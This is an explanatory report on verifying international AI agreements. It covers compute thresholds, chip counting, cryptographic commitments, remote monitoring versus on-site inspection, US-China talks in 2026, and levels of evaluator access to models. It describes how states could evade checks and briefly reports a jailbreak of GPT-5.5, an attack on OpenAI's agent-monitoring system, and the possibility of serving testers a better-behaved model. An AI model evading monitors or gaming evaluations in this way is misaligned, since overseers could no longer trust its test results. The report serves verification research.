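# Remote and ledger-based verification of AI rules, compared with on-site inspection

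## What has to be checked, from where, and how a state can obstruct it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. For decades, nuclear and chemical agreements have relied on inspectors, cameras, seals and satellites to do this. No treaty in force sets up a comparable system for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 a small group of researchers has been working out what one could look like. Several of their proposals would check compliance remotely, through access to AI models, signals from the chips that run them, audit logs (time-ordered records of what a system did) or distributed ledgers (records copied across several parties, to which nobody can add an entry until the others agree). Their proponents hope that a state would find these methods harder to block than visits by inspectors.

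Suppose a group of states agrees to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and a training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. Each government submits a list of its runs, and the verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, has to decide whether to believe it.

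Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break that decision into subgoals. For the 10^26 rule they come to this:

1. The declared work was as described. The models and their outputs came about in the way the government claims, and the models, data and code have the properties it claims for them (a passed safety test, for instance).
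2. The known data centers did nothing else.
3. There are no hidden data centers, and no large scattered collections of chips that would do the same job.

Suppose a government declares one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP at one site. The verifier may confirm every detail of that run and still miss a second one, carried out either in the same building during months when its computers were supposedly answering customers' questions, or in a building that no outsider knows about. A state that cheats will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery so, as Baker and colleagues point out, the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. If the verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time, a secret run at a known site 90% of the time and a hidden site 30% of the time, the state will use a hidden site and the verifier will have a 30% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues allow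 one exception, for a state that cheats a little in several places at once and combines the gains.

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing publicly available AI products, though much simpler, is not enough. Such tests show nothing about systems that a state keeps for itself, such as those used in a disinformation operation. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester, perhaps from the internet address, and provide a better-behaved model. Some rules also concern a model's history, which its answers don't show.

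### Why the checking starts with chips

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them. The weights start out random. During training, the program feeds the model a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of word fragments. Running the finished model, called inference, involves the same sort of arithmetic, but the weights don't change. The chips multiply a question through the weights to produce an answer. In newer training methods, the model writes long answers, a program scores them, and the scores guide the next change to the weights, so a good part of a training run can look like ordinary use from the outside.

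A common approximation is that training on text takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion fragments would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. A verifier who can trust the declared model and data can therefore calculate the size of the run without relying on the government's figure.

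The run would need about 32,000 leading data center chips of 2023 working for ninety days. In practice, each chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in that time. With a hundred of these chips, the run would take 79 years.

This is the main reason verification proposals count chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, makes the case in more detail. Advanced AI requires computing power, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. The equipment fills large buildings, so it is easier to detect than data or algorithms. Because it is physical, a supplier can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy a file. Its capacity can be quantified. The supply chain also depends on few companies, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the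 most advanced AI chips. Verifiers could also measure electricity use, but Baker and colleagues note that electricity has many more uses than AI chips do.

Counting chips has limits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting capacity in another country as a way around any check that depends on where the hardware went. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they concede that a powerful model may not have to run at that scale to be dangerous. Even a correct count doesn't show that the rule was worth having, because a model can stay under 10^26 FLOP and still be dangerous.

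### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every proposal for remote checking uses two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. One widely used kind, SHA-256, turns any file, from a one-line note to a complete set of model weights, into 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the contents of a large file, and there is no known practical way to make two files with the same hash.

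This lets an operator (the company or state that runs the hardware) give the verifier a hash of today's log while keeping the log itself secret. If the verifier later asks for the log, it hashes what it receives and compares the two hashes. A hash handed over in advance is called a commitment, because the operator can no longer swap in a different log unnoticed, although the original log could still have been false.

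A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot produce a new one. A chip that holds a private key can sign statements about its own identity, location or software, called attestations. The check shows that somebody in control of the key signed this exact message. If the operator extracts the key from the chip, it can sign false statements that also pass the check.

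So neither tool can show that a record is true. To establish that, a verifier needs a link between the record and what the chips physically did, and the designs for checking logs are attempts to provide one.

### Who has to agree, and how often

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose agreement they need. Five need no one's agreement: satellite and heat imaging, whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. They call these national technical means, the arms control term for satellites and other intelligence tools that a state uses without the permission of the state it is monitoring. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the suspected state to let inspectors in. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need rules on how manufacturers build the hardware.

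That is a sensible way to plan a treaty. To work out what a state can block, it helps more to ask what the state has to permit and for how long.

| Method | What the state must allow | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing from outside, such as satellites | Nothing | The state can hide the site but cannot stop the looking |
| Remote access to a model, code or records | A working connection for as long as the checking lasts | Closing an account |
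| Devices or chips that report from the site | Entry to install them, then power and a line out | Unplugging them, or blocking the line |
| On-site inspection | Entry, every time | Denying a visa or shutting a gate |

Satellites and remote access both let verifiers work without travelling, but only remote access needs the state's consent, which the state can withdraw at any time. Remote access is also in one respect easier to stop than an inspection, because outsiders can't immediately distinguish obstruction from a technical fault. An inspector turned back by border police can report the refusal at once, but when a remote account stops working, the cause could be sabotage, an expired certificate or a broken cable, and for a day or so nobody outside can tell which.

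On-site devices fall between remote checks and inspections. Installing them requires the same kind of access as an inspection, though perhaps only once. After that, the operator supplies the electricity and usually the network connection, and can withhold either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that would provide remote evidence that their measurements are genuine and that the devices are intact. This would make tampering detectable, but it wouldn't replace any missing measurements.

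Chips already in circulation don't have built-in reporting, as Wasil and colleagues note. New chips could come with it, which seems to avoid the problem of entry, but they would still be in the operator's building and on the operator's power supply.

The methods also depend on each other more than the table suggests. An inspector in a data center can see the hardware but not what it has computed, and Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips keep activity logs. Satellite monitoring also works better with some cooperation. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow included promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar promises for AI. Whistleblowers don't need any government's consent, but a determined government can physically keep its engineers away from anyone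 they might talk to.

### Five forms of obstruction

A state might have 40,000 chips at a declared site, all officially used to answer customers' questions, and want to divert 32,000 of them to an undeclared run for three months.

A state can refuse verification by denying inspectors visas or never agreeing to the power meters. It can delay by accepting everything in principle and then spending twelve weeks on the paperwork, by which time the run is over. It can cut off devices already in place by unplugging the camera, revoking the credentials or expelling the technicians. It can falsify records by handing over a log that wrongly shows the 32,000 chips answering questions all summer. Or it can conceal the work by moving it to a site that is on no list. Inspectors under the nuclear and chemical agreements have faced all these kinds of obstruction.

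Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each of their ten verification methods, and nearly all of these involve falsifying or concealing something. A state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water. It could build one inside a power plant, where heavy electricity use attracts no attention, or buy the chips through shell companies. It could doctor the logs before inspectors arrive, or do the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. If chips report on themselves, it could alter their firmware (the low-level software that comes with the chip) or fake their location.

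The forms of obstruction differ most in whether the verifier notices them. When a state refuses, delays or cuts off verification, the verifier knows that evidence is missing. It doesn't know this if the state successfully falsifies or conceals evidence, because it then accepts false evidence or takes an incomplete declaration for a complete one. Delay can also lead to undetected concealment. The verifier knows it is waiting during a twelve-week delay, but if the state uses that time to clean up the site, the verifier may find nothing wrong when it arrives.

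A verifier is better off being blocked than being fooled. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal as a breach in its own right, and that other parties may presume the worst from it, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Nobody can invoke such a clause against a falsified log that looks fine. This complicates the case for remote methods, because being hard to block is useful only if the method is also hard to fool. For example, a reporting chip that a state cannot switch off, but whose location it can fake, may leave the verifier worse off than an inspection that the state cancels.

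Experts have not settled how hard the technical methods are to fool. Baker and colleagues, who are generally optimistic, expect that states could get round both chip-based checks and external devices until research makes substantial progress. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed about whether checks built into hardware would ever work between states. The most optimistic estimated it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the least optimistic thought it impossible.

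### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a rule like the one above. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording. The two versions are nearly the same, apart from the Trump administration's preference for the term "super intelligence", and neither sets any limits.

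US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

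The US-China agreement to keep humans in control of military AI is the nearest thing to a rule the talks have produced, but it is shaky. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting contains it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It would also be far harder to check than a limit on training runs. Baker and colleagues note that specialised military systems may need only modest computing power, so counting chips would not find them. Nor would power meter readings show whether an officer really weighed a decision before approving it.

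*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News* (聯合新聞網), gave 27 November as the date for the next session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear how far Washington wants to go. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

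The United States and China are in dispute over chips, which a verifier would most want to count. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, a verification scheme that relies on features inside the chip will need the cooperation of Chinese manufacturers as well as Nvidia.

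A foreign verifier would be asking for access that neither China nor the United States has much practice in giving, even to its own independent evaluators. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but that the rules don't provide for independent evaluators to stay inside a company while it trains a model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed embedding such evaluators in the United States, but American regulation doesn't require this either.

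## Four views on remote monitoring and on-site inspection

Researchers disagree about how much of this access a verifier needs, and about whether people or devices should have it. Some want continuous remote monitoring, with inspectors in reserve. Others would send inspectors first, because tamper-proof AI chips do not yet exist. A third group would rather not depend on either, and wants several kinds of evidence that a state would have to defeat separately. Sceptics doubt that governments will accept any method that reveals enough to be useful.

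### Monitoring first, inspectors in reserve

The case for monitoring starts from what international inspectorates already do. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University gave about sixty arms control professionals, researchers and students two days to work with its treaty data. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sorted 99 compliance mechanisms, from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015, by who inspects. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an international organisation inspects 47.4% of the time. Hundreds of governments can't easily organise visits to one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

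These organisations use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material isn't used in weapons, keeps cameras and seals at declared facilities. The organisation that watches for nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new AI treaty organisation to work in a similar way. It would rely mainly on a monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would follow up on anomalies and requests from member states, and would routinely visit the largest sites.

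Remote monitoring is attractive because it can cover the days when inspectors are away. If a training run takes ninety days, inspectors who spend two days at a site every quarter would see two of them, while a power meter would record power use on all ninety. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, so on most days at most sites, any evidence it gets has to come from equipment.

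But frequent use doesn't show that a method resists obstruction. The database records what treaties provide for, so a camera that a government switched off after a year would count the same as one that ran for thirty. The host states had also already let somebody in to install the cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the ratio but not the two rates behind it, and those may rest on few cases, since there are only 99 mechanisms. Permanent organisations probably favour equipment because they have the staff and budget to maintain it. That is a reason to expect an AI inspectorate to do the same, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a state objects.

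The proposed network's four sources of data also differ in who can cut them off. Export records come from the countries that sell the chips, so a buyer can't withhold them, though it can keep chips out of the records by smuggling them. Electricity data come from the grid of the country under suspicion, so that country could withhold them. Cloud companies hold the usage data and have to obey the law wherever they operate. Those who provide data voluntarily can stop at any time.

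The most detailed plan for doing without inspectors is *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), which deals with nuclear missiles. Morić and Korda wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, as a stopgap for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation three years earlier, Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". Morić and Korda saw little chance of a new treaty with regular inspections.

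Morić and Korda would rely on satellites instead, with the host state's help. Under ordinary national technical means, a state promises only not to interfere. Under what they call cooperative technical means, it also displays its weapons. The United States might choose a Russian silo and name a time, and Russia would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. Submarines in port would open their hatches. To show that no warheads were leaving a storage site, the host could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, and radar satellites would detect the traces of any truck.

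Some history supports their view. Parts of the US arms control community concluded as early as 1965 that a limit on missile launchers needed no on-site inspection, according to a study declassified in 2025 by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency. The US Senate never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979, but both sides kept to it until 1986 and checked each other by satellite and other intelligence. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the US State Department still said "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any large scale.

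Morić and Korda claim that an agreement of this kind would be easier to negotiate, but not that it would be harder to block. Russia could still block verification by keeping its silo doors shut, since satellite photographs of the closed silos wouldn't show which ones held missiles. Morić and Korda also expect the agreement to catch fewer violations at first than a treaty with inspections, and they want inspectors back when politics allows, to check the declarations that everything else depends on.

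Satellite monitoring of missile silos has no obvious equivalent for AI. A satellite image of an open silo shows roughly what the treaty covers, but a data center with its roof off would look the same whether it was training a model or answering questions. The host would have to give inspectors a connection to its computers, which it could cut off. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute, many governments also found it highly unsatisfactory that only states able to afford sophisticated satellites could do the checking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that all ten promises in their data not to interfere with such monitoring come from treaties between two states, so including one in an AI treaty with many members would be new.

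### Inspectors first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from its Technical Governance Team, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research until it can proceed safely. Anyone who holds this view will be reluctant to wait five years for verification technology and will readily accept on-site inspectors.

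Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare two ways of finding out where AI chips are. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, the chips can report their own location, which they determine by exchanging messages with servers around the world and measuring the delay. This second method requires no visits and may reveal only the chips' approximate location. But according to MIRI's *Summary* of the work, published in March 2026, a well-resourced attacker could extract a current chip's private key and fake its location, whereas inspections could begin "almost immediately".

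Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, as in their plan for limiting bandwidth. When a training run is spread over many groups of chips, the groups have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes, at two bytes each, while an answer to a customer's question is a few kilobytes. An operator could therefore connect 128 chips tightly to each other and give them only a low-bandwidth link to the outside, with enough capacity for the answers but far too little for the corrections. Inspectors would check the cabling and cameras would record it afterwards, without any need to examine code. However, developers keep finding ways to send corrections less often, and Scher and Thiergart count advances in distributed training among the main difficulties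 for any verification scheme.

They would not rely on inspectors alone. To show what the chips have computed, they too want activity records, re-runs of some of the work on a computer that both sides trust, and eventually secure devices attached to the chips. Most of this needs years of research. They would also keep remote monitoring, with cameras that run after the inspectors leave. They disagree with Andersson Sundén and colleagues largely about what should come first.

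The plan would need many inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a single missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Stationing thirty people at each of twenty data centers would take six hundred, while the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has about a hundred. Inspectors there and at the IAEA earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it already loses experienced people. It may well take a senior engineer to notice that someone has altered a chip, or that a log doesn't match the machine it supposedly came from, though not to count chips.

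The number of sites could grow too. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Seven would be enough for a run that needs 32,000 chips, so a state determined to cheat would have a strong reason to avoid the large data centers where inspectors are. MIRI proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards and concentrating them in fewer places, which would make inspection easier but an agreement harder to negotiate.

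Scher and Thiergart admit that governments may be reluctant to grant the access. MIRI adds that inspections would require a tighter and more detailed agreement than self-reporting chips would. The proposal assumes substantial political will from the start, and a government with that much will might also agree to many other measures.

### Several kinds of evidence at once

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification rather than choosing between devices and people. They draw on existing research and eighteen interviews with experts. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

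| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Records of what each chip did | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | A check of that traffic against the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
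| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Everything depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

On-site inspection isn't one of the six, although someone has to enter the building to install the taps and sensors and check that nobody has tampered with them. Satellite images count only as a supplement.

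If three layers each have an even chance of exposing a secret run, a state that must get past all three has a one-in-eight chance of hiding it. With six such layers, the chance falls to one in sixty-four. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and Baker and colleagues call them "largely" independent. A government that expels the foreign technicians who maintain the taps will probably remove the power meters at the same time. The expulsion wouldn't affect spies and whistleblowers, which is a good argument for including them.

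The layers that rely on people are also the ones that are ready. If two hundred people know about a secret run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If only twenty know, it drops to 18%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which real employees don't. If a government arrests the first whistleblower, for example, that changes the odds that others will report. Interviews have a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help, but that governments could abuse it. More generally, they worry that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power, and they would require several parties to approve any enforcement step.

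*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes four pessimistic assumptions. Developers will be able to split training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Algorithms will improve fast, so that a given number of chips can do much more. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. A future treaty may have to cover even that work.

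They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

This seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who think states could verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The contradiction is especially surprising because Aaron Scher is an author of both reports. The reports differ mainly in how much access they assume. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in. Harack and colleagues assume that the chips may be doing secret military work, in which case almost no government would want foreigners near them, so their approach needs hardware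 that reveals less. In their view, satellites and spies can't make up for the lack of access because they show only roughly what another state is doing, such as how much it builds.

Ben Harack, the report's lead author, describes one solution in more detail in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). Special hardware in each data center would produce a commitment to every computation. Later, the operator would take the underlying data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee. Machines there would confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests, and release only the results. This would protect the operator's secrets and keep the verifier's tests secret, so that a state couldn't prepare a model to pass them. But the two governments would first have to agree on where to put the neutral data center and build one that both trust.

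A group of Chinese and Western researchers also favours a combination. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as complementary. The researchers want the two countries to do research on verification that both can trust. They are cautious about the result because the methods vary in maturity and nobody has yet identified arrangements that both governments would accept.

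Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more confident. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* says that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers needn't be the only ones to hold the records. Few cryptographers would dispute that, but the proof doesn't cover the link between the chips and the record, which a hostile government would attack first.

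According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### The sceptics

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. Daley retells the story in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, and points out that the numbers came from each government's political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not from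 scientists. Both governments also knew that inspections were opportunities for espionage.

Daley builds on an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state won't sign unless it can see enough to be sure that its rival is complying. But whatever its inspectors see may also help it in a later war, so the rival wants to show as little as possible. A level of access that satisfies both doesn't always exist. The problem is worst when satellites don't show enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

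Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, fixed in place and have one purpose. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are as conspicuous as a silo field, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. A verifier checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. It could also use the answers to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computers in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are.

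Remote monitoring can also reveal sensitive information. Suppose a data center tells the verifier each day how many chips are in use. The count stays close to 32,000 for eleven weeks, falls to 3,000 for nine days, and then goes back up. The verifier can guess that a large training run failed and that the engineers took nine days to recover. Over a year, it could learn how often the developer starts new experiments and how reliable its equipment is. Daley adds that an adversary could combine such data with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store everything and analyze it again in five years with better AI, so a government that agrees to report one seemingly harmless number can't be sure what others will later infer from it.

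Daley's answer is to require filterability. The system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the verifier to ignore what it shouldn't have seen isn't enough. Daley says it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for AI data centers and make it withstand a hostile state.

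Harack is more hopeful, and makes the good point that inspectors notice and remember things they weren't sent to look at. With a computer program, both sides can read all the code before it runs and make sure it keeps no information it doesn't need. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated how two organisations can inspect such code together and run it on each other's private data. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of newer chips that shields a computation from outsiders. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets against a determined attempt by the United States or China.

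Even a perfect version of Harack's method would answer only part of Daley's objection. The method hides the inputs to a check but not the results, and the series of results reveals the developer's schedule. Reporting less often would help. A single pass or fail each quarter would reveal very little, but a ninety-day training run might end before the result arrived.

This illustrates Daley's main claim, that each improvement in AI verification tends to make another problem worse. Better analysis catches more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data, so states release less. That leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. The pattern is plausible, although Daley offers it as a warning and has no way to measure how strong the effect would be.

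Daley also doubts that the leading country would take part if it expected to stay ahead. The article's scheme, in which both sides declare large training runs in advance, works only if each side fears surprise more than it values secrecy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

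### Where the disagreements lie

MIRI, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all think that a capable state could fake at least some of the remote evidence that present hardware provides. They differ over how long fixing this would take. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think a working system could take up to five years. Until then, anyone who wants to verify a limit on training has to rely on inspectors, spies and informants.

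Hidden sites are a problem for both methods, because reporting devices work only where someone has installed them and inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would miss a few concealed warheads, but argue that a stockpile big enough to matter would be visible. That argument is less reassuring for AI if seven ordinary-looking buildings can do the work of one huge one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists active concealment among the subjects it has not investigated enough.

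**Is remote monitoring harder to cut off?** None of these authors argues at length that it is. The best evidence comes from Russia's suspension of New START, after which inspections stopped but the United States could still use satellites to rule out a large build-up. However, the satellites never needed Russia's permission, whereas devices in a data center would need the host's. Once installed, devices keep working if the host does nothing, while inspectors can't come without a visa. That might protect monitoring from neglect and slow paperwork, but hardly from a government that has decided to end it. For AI, the evidence left after such a decision would mostly come from observing data centers from outside, which shows how large they are but very little about what they compute.

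**Are there consequences for blocking verification?** Morić and Korda observe that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of one. If so, much of any method's value depends on how other governments respond when it stops working. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful patron. Most of the technical work doesn't cover responses. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, analyzes how to detect a violation but leaves open what response would deter one.

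## What remote access to a model can establish

Access to the model itself has been used more than any other remote method. AI companies have let outsiders test their models for several years, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access. Nearly all of this experience comes from companies that wanted to cooperate, or at least to be seen cooperating, so it probably makes remote access look better than it would be between rival states.

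### From an account to a desk

In the simplest form of access, the evaluator uses an account to type questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls this black-box access. It works well for showing that a model can do something, because a single success, such as a working attack on a bank's software, is enough evidence. It is much less reliable for showing that a model can't do something. The developer's filters may have blocked an answer that the model could have given without them, limits on the number of queries may leave too small a sample, or the evaluator may not have found the right wording. If a thousand prompts produce no dangerous answers, such answers probably come up less than about 0.3% of the time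 for prompts of that kind, but the evaluator still knows little about other kinds.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculation. The evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers between question and answer. The developer might also allow fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. This is useful when a model refuses to answer, because training on examples of compliance can remove the refusals and reveal what information it can provide. But the work still runs on the developer's machines, and the evaluator has to trust that the numbers come from the right model.

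With white-box access, the evaluator gets the model's weights and design. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer would probably insist on a secured environment, such as a guarded room with a computer that has no outside connection. There the evaluator can run tests and count the weights. But checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP also requires knowing how much data the model was trained on. A file of one trillion weights is the same size whether the developer trained it on 2 trillion word fragments, well below the limit, or on 17 trillion, just above it.

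To find out which, the evaluator needs training records, code and data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this outside-the-box access and treats it as separate from other kinds of access, since a developer could provide either the weights or the logs alone. In practice, developers decide what access outsiders get, and often allow only black-box access. Even complete logs may be false, and checking them requires rerunning some of the recorded work.

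Working inside a company helps an evaluator learn what to ask for. Some of the most useful findings concern things that customers never use. In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that assesses AI risks, published the results of a three-week attack on the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR said that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities. Outside review can also find weaknesses in a company's own arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and framing METR criticised.

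The companies had invited these reviews. METR (2025) had earlier reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and found the company's redactions justified on balance. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. Working from a desk at the company also isn't really remote access, because the evaluator has to enter the building every day, much like the American inspectors at Votkinsk.

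### Which model is answering?

Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work of verification is the same whatever the rule. Verifiers have to identify which models, data and code the operator used so that somebody can test them, because even a careful test is useless if it is run on the wrong model.

This problem arises even when the developer and the tester are on good terms. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past them, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the version customers received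 was fixed.

Researchers have made good progress on a commercial version of this problem. Many companies rent out the same freely downloadable models, and a dishonest company could advertise a good model but answer prompts with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor sends the company a few hundred prompts and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write each answer. Very unlikely answers suggest that the company used a different model.

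Suppose 1% of the real model's answers and 20% of a substitute's are that unlikely. An honest company would produce about three of them in 300 answers. A company that secretly used the substitute a tenth of the time would produce about nine, which an honest company would reach in fewer than one test in 200. Real audits are harder because honest companies run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* therefore adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and compares the count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. On real providers of two model families, the test met its false-alarm criterion for all 26 honest services and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents.

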